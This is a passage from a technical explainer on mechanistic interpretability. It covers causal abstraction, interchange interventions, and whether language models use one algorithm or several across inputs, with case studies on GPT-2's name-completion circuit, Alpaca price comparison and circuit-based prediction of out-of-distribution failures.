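Showing that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network takes much more testing, because the claim also covers interventions. A single variable has 12,769 × 12,769 pairs of base and source inputs to test, or about 163 million. If the swap succeeded for every pair, and so did all swaps of the other variables and of several variables at once, these results would establish the abstraction for interchange interventions, but only under the alignment map the researchers used. Another map might support a rival algorithm equally well.

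A match on every input is neither sufficient nor necessary to show that one algorithm produces the answers and its rivals don't. The XOR network passed every swap for two different algorithms. But we can see from the copying network's weights that one unit carries every number up to 10, without trying all eleven inputs. Nanda and colleagues likewise argued for rotation from their network's weights and the effects of removing particular frequencies.

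This weakens an assumption on both sides of the dispute, that an algorithm must be the network's mechanism if it matches the network on every input. Someone who defends an algorithm within a restricted domain can't treat a perfect score there as proof of mechanism, even if no inputs exist outside it. For example, the modular addition network has no input for 113 or above, so nobody can use a larger number to rule out the clock or the pizza account, and researchers still have to decide between them.

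## Networks that use different algorithms on different inputs

A high-level algorithm may fit a network only on some inputs because the network uses a different algorithm on the others. For example, a network that has only partly replaced memorised sums with a general rule would use both, and the rule would correctly describe how it handles every sum except the memorised ones. Defenders and critics of restricted algorithms have both assumed that a network has one algorithm for a task. In this example, each algorithm would explain the network within its own range, as defenders claim, but critics would still be right that neither is the mechanism for the whole task.

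### Adding three numbers

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a method. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which makes 1,000 possible inputs, until it solved the task perfectly. Call the numbers X, Y and Z. The candidate algorithms differ in what the network has stored partway through:

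- one number by itself (X, Y or Z), because it has not added anything yet
- the sum of two numbers (X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z), with the remaining number still to add
- the total of all three.

Interchange interventions can distinguish a network that computes X + Y + Z by first storing X + Y from one that first stores Y + Z. Suppose the base input is 4 + 2 + 8 and the source input is 2 + 9 + 7. If the network stores X + Y, swapping in the source's value replaces 6 with 11, and the answer should change from 14 to 19. If it stores Y + Z, the swap replaces 10 with 16, and the answer should be 20.

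The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for each quantity in each of the model's twelve layers. They could find X, Y and Z separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, the partial sums matched some of the time, and X + Y matched better than the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 has access to X when it processes Y, but not yet to Z.

The candidate that stores the total matched the network perfectly in every layer, but it predicts only that swapping in everything relevant to the answer will produce the source input's answer. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model.

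A combined algorithm divides the inputs among several candidates. It might store X + Y when X is at most 3, Y + Z when X is 4 to 6, and the total when X is larger. Pîslar and colleagues find the division with a greedy search:

1. For each candidate, try the swap in both directions for every pair of inputs. Score the pair 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. Rank the inputs by how well they score with all the others. Add them to a group in that order, as long as the group's average score stays at or above a chosen threshold.
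3. Compare the candidates' groups, assign the largest group to its candidate, and set those inputs aside.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no candidate reaches the threshold. The trivial model gets whatever is left.

The paper's small worked example has eight inputs and a threshold of 0.4. One candidate averages only 0.29 over all 28 pairs, but 0.45 on a group of five inputs. The other candidate has no successful swaps among the remaining three, so those inputs are assigned to the trivial model.

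With a threshold of 100%, every group is a clique like the ones researchers found earlier in BERT. Pîslar and colleagues considered this threshold too rigid because a single failed swap can exclude an input. A lower threshold tolerates some failures.

### Faithfulness and strength

Pîslar and colleagues measure a combined algorithm in two ways. Its faithfulness is its IIA. Its strength is the share of inputs for which it makes a claim about intermediate steps:

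strength = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

It is easy to get a high score on either measure alone. If we assign every input to the trivial model, faithfulness is 100% and strength is 0%. If we assign every input to X + Y, strength is 100%, but many swaps may fail. In layer 7 of the addition model, combinations of candidates were stronger than single candidates at faithfulness thresholds of 90% to 100%, but combining them made little difference at 80%.

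The second task was to judge formulas such as "not (not X and Y)" true or false. Each formula has two statements that can each be true or false, three places for an optional "not", and either "and" or "or", which makes 64 inputs. A network could work out the part in brackets and then reverse it, or it could use De Morgan's laws to turn this example into "X or not Y". In layer 10, no candidate alone covered more than half the inputs at 100% faithfulness, but one combination of candidates covered 75% and another 88%. At a faithfulness threshold of 80%, each candidate alone covered all the inputs.

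Each of these combinations could describe a single algorithm at different stages. For some inputs, the one that covered 88% stores whether the first statement has its own "not", and for others it stores the statement's value after both negations. A network that applies the negations one after another would store both in turn, and by layer 10 it might have got further with some formulas than with others. Similarly, a network that always adds X and Y first will store X by itself before it stores X + Y. Pîslar and colleagues describe their candidates as different points in a computation. Their results are good evidence that one layer holds different quantities for different inputs, but weaker evidence that the network changes its algorithm. A mixture of X + Y and Y + Z would be more convincing evidence of such a change, because those sums belong to different orders of addition.

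### The lookup-table objection

If researchers can divide the inputs however they like, they can deal with any failure by moving the input to another group. In the extreme case, every input has its own rule, and the combined algorithm is a table of inputs and answers. Its strength would be 100%, because strength doesn't depend on how many rules an explanation needs. Its faithfulness couldn't fall either, because a group of one input contains no pairs to swap. If we compare only outputs, two useless rules are enough for a true-or-false task, "always true" for some inputs and "always false" for the rest.

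Pîslar and colleagues avoided the extreme case by starting from a short, fixed list of candidates. But even with only two candidates, there are more than 10³⁰ ways to assign each of 64 inputs to one of them or to a leftover group, and they chose their groups using the same swaps they then scored. The 75% and 88% therefore measure how well the groups fit known results, not how well anyone could have predicted those results.

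Luck alone can't explain groups this large. If every swap had an independent 50% chance of success, the largest group among 64 inputs in which all swaps succeed would usually have only about five members. The more serious concern is that swaps can succeed for reasons unrelated to the proposed algorithm.

In the model that Li and colleagues trained on "(first and second) or third", a site that tracked the third statement appeared to track the final answer when "first and second" was false, because the two are then equal. When "first and second" is true, the final answer is always true, so swaps among those inputs succeed without showing what the site tracks. Both groups of inputs therefore looked well explained, although swaps between the groups often failed.

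Li and colleagues treated the division as a sign that their algorithm lacked a variable, though it could also have suggested that the model used two algorithms. They added a variable for "first and second", found a site that matched it almost perfectly, and could then explain both groups with a single algorithm. The greedy search of Pîslar and colleagues scores only swaps within groups, so it wouldn't detect that a missing variable had been mistaken for a second algorithm.

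### Predicting which algorithm a new input gets

A division of inputs by algorithm is more than a table of known cases if we can use it to predict what the network will do with new inputs. Geiger and colleagues argue that, to generalise, a system must be able to apply the same algorithmic template to an open-ended range of inputs. To predict which template a new input will get, we need either a boundary that we can state in advance or a part of the network that switches between templates.

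Li and colleagues test for a boundary by training a classifier to assign new inputs to groups. In one experiment, Gemma 2 2B read a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as "Who filled a cup?" The proposed algorithm finds the relevant statement's position and then retrieves the name there. Only 24% of input pairs passed the swaps in both directions. The inputs that fitted well were mostly questions about the first three statements or the last one. IIA was 90% on new prompts selected by this rule and 98% on those selected by a classifier using the model's internal features.

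Being able to predict where an algorithm fits isn't always enough to show that the network uses it there. Li and colleagues also examined a site in Llama 3.1 8B that was supposed to store the language spoken in a city. Its overall IIA was 14.3%, but it reached about 98% within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities, and a classifier could predict the groups with 90% accuracy. Replacing English with English should change nothing, however, so a high IIA within such a group is little evidence that the site stores a language. Li and colleagues concluded that the site does not represent language in general.

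The case for several algorithms is stronger if researchers can also find what takes over when the first one fails. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, did this for the task of retrieving an item from a list. Suppose the base is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" In the source, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the model's internal state at the last word from the source run into the base run. Without the swap, the answer is "tea". With it, the answer depends on what the state contains:

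- **A position.** The model looks up the second statement and answers "jam".
- **The word in the question.** The model looks up Ann and answers "ale".
- **A direct pointer to the answer.** The model looks for "pie" and answers "pie".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three mechanisms in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When a small Gemma model read lists of 20 statements, position almost completely determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the other two mechanisms became more important.

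They then built a combined algorithm that adds up a score from each mechanism. Position contributes a bell curve, which is wider for positions in the middle of the list, while each of the other mechanisms favours a single item. On held-out combinations of positions, the combined algorithm's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.5 from giving every item the same probability. The formula has 44 adjustable numbers, whereas a lookup table would need an entry for each of the 8,000 combinations. These results largely answer the lookup-table objection for this task.

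But the researchers found that the network uses all three mechanisms at once instead of switching between them. The mechanisms can strengthen or weaken one another. When the question is about an item nearer the middle of the list, one mechanism weakens and the others compensate. For many inputs, there may be no single answer to which algorithm the network is using.

### Circuits for variants of one task

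Researchers who look for circuits usually average each connection's importance over many examples of a task and get one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows that such a circuit can score well even if it combines more than one mechanism. The researchers mixed sums with list-retrieval questions and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches an empty circuit, the result scored 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on retrieval. Circuits found on each task separately scored only 0.12 and −0.17 on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15% also appeared in the sums circuit alone, 55% in the retrieval circuit alone and 28% in both.

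The researchers then looked for mixtures within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of content. For example, a name-completion sentence might have three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task, in up to three models. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

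| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| List retrieval | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. Still, complete failure was rare, and the circuits shared many connections. The median overlap, measured as the share of connections in either circuit that appear in both, was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Since all the circuits were the same size, an overlap of 0.45 means that each contained about 62% of the other's connections.

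It is unclear whether the 86 one-way pairs involve different algorithms. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but not the other way round. Adding three numbers may need an extra step, in which case the model could be using one algorithm for both.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of different mechanisms. The researchers checked them by grouping examples according to which connections mattered in each, without using the variant labels. This is less open to the lookup-table objection than grouping examples by whether an algorithm succeeds on them. The method separated the two variants well in all seven pairs, and in four the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. But random grouping also produced a boundary in two of the seven, and for the other 129 pairs the method was not consistently better than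 random grouping.

### Different circuits for the same copying task

Circuits can also differ when the network does the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave models five random words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again. The correct continuation is the sixth word. The researchers drew the words from four bands by their frequency in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. With three samples per condition and five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this produced 75 circuits.

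The circuits differed between bands, but almost as much within a band. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The search tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. Even the tiny XOR network had dozens of working circuits, and when several work equally well, small differences between samples can determine which one the search keeps.

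Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. Connections found in only one condition produced no correct answers by themselves. When added to the connections common to all five conditions, they improved accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. The connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Those found in all five recovered only 14% in the largest model, so the shared computation doesn't depend on one fixed set of connections.

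They also swapped internal states between bands. In models with more than 70 million parameters, IIA was at least 0.94 and nearly the same whether or not both inputs came from the same band. These scores are weaker evidence for a single mechanism than they seem, because the swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 11 of 12 in one model. The state there may already contain the answer, so swapping it reveals little about how the model found it.

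A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried their circuit-finding procedure on small transformers trained on a task with two rules. A cue at the start indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the memorised answers on feed-forward blocks. The procedure found circuits for the two rules with an average overlap of only 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct, though mechanisms in a large pretrained model might be harder to separate.

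A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with circuits that differed between bands but transferred well.

### Why both results can be right

One of the two papers varies word frequency, and the other varies sentence structure. Replacing a common word with a rare one leaves the copying task unchanged, but adding a third person or asking about a later item in a list can change what the model has to work out. A model could therefore use one mechanism for all word frequencies and several for different sentence structures.

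The results agree where the tasks are most alike. Sequence completion is also a copying task, and all nine pairs of its variants transferred in both directions. Many transfers failed in list retrieval, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues have independent evidence that the mechanisms change with position.

One-way transfer also occurred in the frequency experiment. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored 71.7% on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. This explanation can't account for the one-way transfers between task variants, where all the circuits were the same size, but it is another reason not to treat one-way transfer as proof of a second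 algorithm.

The paper on task variants would be more convincing if it had repeated its searches. It estimated noise by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't measure how much the circuits would differ if the search were rerun on different examples of the same variant. Those differences were a large source of variation in the Pythia models.

### Families of prompts

Language models may use different mechanisms for different sentence structures in the name-completion task. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt that a model answered correctly. To find which signals from earlier parts of the model made each attention head attend to a particular word, they removed signals until the head's attention to that word dropped below a threshold.

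GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clear families, depending on whether the right answer was the first or second name in the pair. The answer is the second name in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" and the first in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". Pythia-160M's circuits instead formed smaller families based on the wording of the sentence.

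In GPT-2 small, the same attention head copies the name to the output in both families, but it receives very different signals. When the answer comes second, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labeled "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer comes first, the signals seem to reflect more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these labels, which Franco and colleagues call suggestive. The labels fit better than chance for about 63% of the GPT-2 signals they tested.

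Comparing connections alone could miss this difference, because one connection can carry different signals on different prompts, so circuits with the same connections can do different things. Two circuits can also do the same thing through different connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments don't test for this kind of specialisation.

Anyone can check the order of the names before running the model, so this division is much better constrained than one that researchers fit to a list of failures. But as Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one family also works on the other. Until someone runs that test, the two families could be two algorithms or two routes through the same algorithm.

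## Tests that separate a restricted domain from a wrong algorithm

Both readings can account for almost any failure once it has happened. Their defenders commit themselves to more if they have to predict what further experiments will find. Three questions are useful for this:

- **Does the algorithm's precondition predict where the match breaks?** A precondition is something that has to be true of an input for the algorithm's steps to work. If the match breaks where the precondition fails, we can state the domain without a list of failures. If it breaks somewhere else, the restriction needs another justification.
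- **Do the same parts keep their jobs beyond the break?** If a separate part interferes, as in the copying network, the explanation of the ordinary cases can stand. If the parts that give the right answers also cause the errors, one description may cover both, and the algorithm may only approximate it.
- **Does a variable found inside the domain predict behaviour outside it?** A variable that the network really uses should help us predict new cases. One that fits the tested inputs by accident should not.

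The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small is a good case for these tests because researchers have studied it outside its domain in several ways.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out this circuit by hand. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which is tiny by current standards, so the circuit now matters mainly as a test case for methods. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The proposed algorithm has three steps:

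1. Find all the names so far, which are Mary, John and John.
2. Remove any name that appears more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

Three groups of heads perform most of this computation. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first one and pass on its position. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject, John) act at the end of the prompt, where they use this information to make later heads attend less to John. Name-mover heads copy whichever name they attend to, which is now mostly Mary. Including four groups of helper heads, the circuit has 26 heads.

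A language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next word and converts the logits into probabilities. Wang and colleagues scored GPT-2 small by subtracting the logit of the other name from the logit of the right name. A score of 0 means the two names are equally likely, and each extra point multiplies the odds in favor of the right name by about 2.7. The average score was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts.

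They also tested each head's function separately. To check that name movers copy names, they calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads sent two signals, indicating which name and which position to avoid. The position signal had the larger effect.

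The account already had gaps on ordinary prompts. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's score. But when they disabled all three name movers, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case, the two scores differed by 3.09, almost as much as the model's normal score.

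### Repeating the other name

Step 2 leaves one name only if exactly one of the two names appears once. Counting the names is enough to check this precondition. It follows from the algorithm's steps, so we can find it without collecting failures.

Wang and colleagues deliberately broke the algorithm by adding a short sentence about the person who receives the object, as in "Mary and John went to the park. Mary was tired. John gave a ball to". Both names now appear twice, so step 2 removes both and step 3 has no name left to output. The model's average score fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it ranked the wrong name above the right one on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%.

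As a control, Wang and colleagues made the added sentence about John instead. John then appears three times and Mary once, so the precondition still holds. The score rose slightly, to 3.64, and the model ranked the wrong name higher on only 0.4% of prompts, so the extra sentence did not hurt performance by itself. The algorithm correctly predicted which of two very similar changes would cause errors, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

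But the algorithm doesn't predict what the model does next. If the model could only remove repeated names, it would choose Mary no more often than John and be right about half the time, but it was right on about 77% of these prompts.

In 2024 another group of researchers measured this more closely. They repeated Mary's name once and then twice, and scored both the full model and the isolated circuit.

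| Prompt | Mentions of Mary | Mentions of John | Score of the full model | Score of the isolated circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 3.484 | 3.119 |
| Mary repeated once | 2 | 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 |
| Mary repeated twice | 3 | 2 | 1.227 | 3.174 |

With two mentions of each name, GPT-2 small still answered correctly about 89% of the time. The difference from 77% probably comes from the choice of sentences. With three mentions of Mary, a model that chose the rarer name would choose John, but GPT-2 small still leaned towards Mary on average.

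Wang and colleagues also describe the task as choosing the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. On ordinary prompts, this rule gives the same answers as the three steps. On the new prompts it always gives Mary, so it predicts the model's remaining preference, but it doesn't predict that the score falls as Mary's name appears more often. The three-step algorithm predicts the fall but not the remaining preference, so neither description predicts both results.

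On the domain restriction reading, the three steps explain prompts on which exactly one name appears once, so we should expect a drop where that condition fails. A critic can reply that GPT-2 small evidently has some way of preferring Mary when both names appear twice. If the model also uses it on ordinary prompts, the precondition would still mark the algorithm's limit correctly, but the three steps would be an incomplete account of how the model produces its answers within that limit. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the extra preference is present on ordinary prompts.

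The algorithm also implies that some changes shouldn't matter, such as a change of place or object. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested this by replacing seven places and seven objects with new words such as "airport" and "coin". The average score fell only from 3.73 to 3.47. One name mover was about as important as before, restoring 1.07 points of the score when tested by itself, compared with 1.02 on the original words. So on average, changing these words has little effect, as the algorithm implies. But an average can hide a few bad cases, and nothing in the precondition indicates that the circuit fails severely on romantic objects.

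### Why the isolated circuit beats the model

The isolated circuit's scores hardly fall when Mary's name appears again, and with three mentions of Mary the circuit scores about 2.6 times as high as the full model. It seems to succeed on prompts for which its algorithm gives no answer. The 2024 researchers traced this to a side effect they called "S2 hacking", after the label S2 for the second mention of the subject.

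The cause is the way researchers isolate a circuit. Wang and colleagues included each head only at particular places in the prompt, and the duplicate-token heads belong to the circuit only at the second "John". Everything else gets an average value, including whatever the heads would have done at the second "Mary". In the original procedure, the averages come from sentences with three different names, so they contain no sign that any name has appeared before. The isolated circuit then runs as follows:

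1. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads detect the repetition as usual.
2. At the second "Mary", the averaged signals carry no information about a repetition.
3. The S-inhibition heads receive a signal about John only, and they steer the name movers away from him.
4. The name movers copy Mary.

In the full model, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", as Wang and colleagues had already noticed. This reduces the advantage of "Mary" over "John", so the score falls.

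The ablation thus restores the precondition that the prompt violates, because inside the isolated circuit only John seems to appear twice. The circuit's high score is evidence about the altered network, not about how GPT-2 small handles these prompts. The gap between the circuit's score and the model's grows from 0.37 on ordinary prompts to 1.95 with three mentions of Mary, so the circuit fits the model less well. Researchers who judged the circuit only by its correct answers would miss this and wrongly conclude that the explanation extends to the new prompts.

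### The same heads on new prompts

The 2024 researchers also looked for the circuits that the full model uses on the new prompts. These circuits contained all of the original circuit's nodes. They shared 92% of its edges when Mary's name appeared twice and 85% when it appeared three times. The differences were mostly extra connections feeding into heads already in the original circuit.

The heads seem to process a repeated Mary much as they process a repeated John, and the two signals then have opposite effects. No separate part takes over, unlike in the copying network.

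A defender can say that the description of the parts is still correct, because the heads detect repetition, suppress names and copy names on both kinds of prompt. On this view, the precondition marks where these operations stop producing a clear answer. This evidence supports the circuit better than ordinary prompts alone did.

A critic can use the same finding to propose a better algorithm. Suppose the heads lower the score of each repeated name, lower the score of the last clause's subject by more, and favour the name whose score they have lowered least. This gives the same answer as removing John when only his name appears twice, and when both names appear twice, Mary still leads, but by less. The three steps would then simplify a weighing process, just as the equality test simplified the weighing of distances in the small same-or-different network. The model's three scores are consistent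 with this account but don't establish it, since other combinations of signals could also produce a falling score.

To test the weighing account, researchers could copy the signal about a repeated Mary from one of the new prompts into an ordinary prompt at different strengths. The three-step algorithm has no value between "repeated" and "not repeated", so if the score fell smoothly as the signal grew, step 2 would be too coarse even on ordinary prompts.

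Some of the heads perform the same function on inputs very unlike the name prompts. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens (words or parts of words), each followed by an exact repeat. Two of the duplicate-token heads were among the three heads in the model that attended most to a token's earlier occurrence. A third head, which had a similar function in the name prompts, didn't show this pattern. In ordinary text it attended mainly to the current word, and attended to an earlier occurrence when that word was a repeated name, so its function seems to be narrower.

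A head's contribution can also change when other heads are disabled. One head normally works against the right name, but it began to support that name after the researchers disabled the name movers. A label such as "copies names" or "opposes the right name" may therefore hold only while the rest of the network runs normally, which is a restriction on internal conditions rather than inputs.

The result for repeated names also may not hold for every change of wording. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* tested seven pairs of name-completion variants in GPT-2 small. In six pairs, only one variant's circuit worked on the other variant, and in the seventh, neither did. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that the connections GPT-2 small relies on differ between sentence templates for the same task. These findings and the repeated-name result could all be correct, because adding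 another mention of Mary changes a prompt less than rewriting the sentence does. Heads shared between prompts can also receive different signals, as in the two families of prompts that Franco and colleagues found.

### Finding the same variables in new prompts

Researchers can also locate one variable of an algorithm on some inputs and then look for it in the same place on others. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpretability at Scale* with Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it whether an item's price lay between two dollar amounts, and it answered correctly 85% of the time.

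"Interpretability at Scale: Identifying Causal Mechanisms in Alpaca" compared four algorithms that would all solve the task perfectly. To locate the algorithms' variables in the network, it extended distributed alignment search to also learn how much of the internal state each variable occupies.

| What the model is supposed to store | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
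| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two limits together as a single range | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two algorithms that check limits are clearly the better fits. They don't conflict, because the algorithm that stores only one check leaves the other check to the final step.

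Wu and colleagues then kept the learned rotation and changed the prompts. A rotation learned on prompts with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 on those prompts and 0.95 on prompts with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. IIA was 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the question and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". With the new answer words, the pattern of scores differed mainly in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as we would expect if the model checks the limits before it chooses a word.

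An experiment on a network with random weights shows why such transfer is useful evidence. The search still found alignments with an IIA of up to 69%, about the same as always predicting the most common answer. But IIA dropped to 0% in all the robustness checks.

Most of these changes left the model's accuracy between 84% and 95%, so Wu and colleagues tested the variables where the model still did well. They also kept the two limits between $2.50 and $7.50 apart, because the model made errors outside that range. This restriction is easy to state in advance, but it excludes the most obvious inputs for studying where the algorithm stops fitting the model.

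Wu and colleagues came closer to finding inputs that the algorithm doesn't fit when they tested 1,000 examples that the model got wrong. The best IIA on these was 0.71, and the scores across layers and positions had a correlation of 0.84 with the original scores. They suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these inputs and narrowly misses the right answer.

The correlation supports this better than the 0.71 does. They compare that score with the model's accuracy on these examples, which is zero because they chose examples the model gets wrong. But the task has only two answers, so when a swap should reverse the correct answer, the model's original wrong answer counts as a match even if the swap has no effect. If about half of the swaps do this, a useless variable would score about 0.5.

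### Predicting which answers will be right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used variables from ordinary prompts to predict when a model would fail on altered ones. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The five tasks were name completion, price comparison, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

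Their most successful method is called counterfactual simulation. For name completion, it works roughly like this:

1. Using ordinary prompts that the model gets right, locate a variable that records whether the answer is the first or the second name.
2. Run the model on an altered prompt and save the state of that variable.
3. Copy this state into runs on many of the ordinary prompts.
4. Count how often the model then gives the name in the expected position. If it usually does, predict that its answer to the altered prompt is correct.

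A correct answer should come from the same mechanism as before. If the variable's state no longer has its usual effect, the model probably didn't compute the variable properly.

Huang and colleagues compared this with two kinds of baseline. One uses the probability the model gives to its own answer as a measure of confidence. The other trains a classifier, called a probe, to tell right answers from wrong ones using an internal state chosen without regard to its role in the algorithm. They scored every method by AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

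| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after the change | Counterfactual simulation | Best confidence score | Probe at the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion with Chinese names | 98%, 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Price comparison in another currency | 96%, 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Exam questions with a misleading extra option | 65%, 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
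| Harry Potter with a reworded question | 97%, 92% | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes tested, and it raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its performance also dropped less when a task became harder. In the city task, the prompt contained two worked examples from a single country. The model's accuracy was 89% when that country was Vietnam and 72% when it was Suriname. The best confidence score fell from 0.933 to 0.739 between these two cases, while counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93.

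The advantage was much less consistent on ordinary prompts. In price comparison, a probe at the last token scored 0.955 on these prompts and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. With another currency, the probe fell to 0.627 and the simulation to 0.856. Many internal features can predict success inside a domain, so researchers need inputs from outside it to tell which are part of the mechanism.

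These results favour a restricted domain over an accidental fit. If the position variable fit the ordinary prompts only by accident, it should not separate right from wrong answers on Chinese names almost perfectly. The results also suggest a different boundary for the domain. "English names only" would be too narrow, because Llama answers most of the prompts with Chinese names correctly. The mechanism seems to operate on some of these prompts and fail on others, and the position variable can be used to tell them apart.

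But none of these changes breaks the algorithm's precondition. Huang and colleagues deliberately changed things that shouldn't affect the solution, such as the currency or the spelling. A prompt that mentions both names twice would break the precondition, because the algorithm would have no correct position to compute.

The near-perfect score on names also depends on whether the expected position comes from the altered prompt or from the model's answer to that prompt. Huang and colleagues allow either. Taking it from the prompt requires knowing the right answer already, so a high score shows where in the model the error occurs, but not that the error can be predicted without that knowledge. Using the model's answer avoids this requirement, but a model that confidently computed the wrong position and then used it would pass the check.

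A variable can also pass every swap and still be a poor predictor of whether the network answers correctly. Huang and colleagues found that, up to a point, variables with a higher IIA predicted correctness better, but some states in early layers had a high IIA and predicted poorly on altered prompts. They suggest that the model computes these states easily whether or not it answers correctly. A high IIA may therefore show that a step exists without showing that the step is related to the network's failures.

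### When the usual circuit stays inactive

Researchers can use a model's circuits to predict how well it generalises, even without a proposed algorithm. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) found that models generalise better when they use a consistent circuit across the parts of a task. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to individual problems. They gave 13 language models the same sums in numerals and in words, such as "44 + 22 =" and "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". Median accuracy was 87.4% for numerals, 36.4% for English words, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

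For each model, the numeric circuit was the 1% of feed-forward units that contributed most to its answers on problems written in numerals. The test measured how strongly the same units contributed when the problem was written in words. The measure uses the model's own answers, so it doesn't require the correct ones.

The overlap between the circuits for numerals and English words averaged 0.145, meaning that about a quarter of the units in each circuit were also in the other. Two random selections would share about 1%. The shared portion was about 14% for Spanish and 13% for Italian. Models with more overlap between numerals and English also did better in English, with a correlation of 0.75, but the sample was small, at 13 models.

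On individual problems, the answer was almost always wrong when the numeric circuit contributed little, and more likely to be right, though still uncertain, when it contributed a lot. De Varda and colleagues conclude that their method predicts failure better than success.

If a model gets "quarantaquattro più ventidue" wrong while its numeric circuit is barely active, the error is poor evidence about how it adds 44 and 22. In that respect it resembles the lookup network's error at 12. If the numeric circuit is active and the answer is still wrong, the fault might be in that circuit, but it could also be in a step before or after it.

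The signal is useful but modest. In Llama-3.1-8B, activity in the numeric circuit explained 11.0% of the variation in whether answers to English problems were correct, compared with 11.9% for a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token. For Spanish, the figures were 5.3% and 20.4%. De Varda and colleagues also point out that their circuits are only sets of active units, and identifying those units doesn't establish what they compute.

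### What successful prediction leaves open

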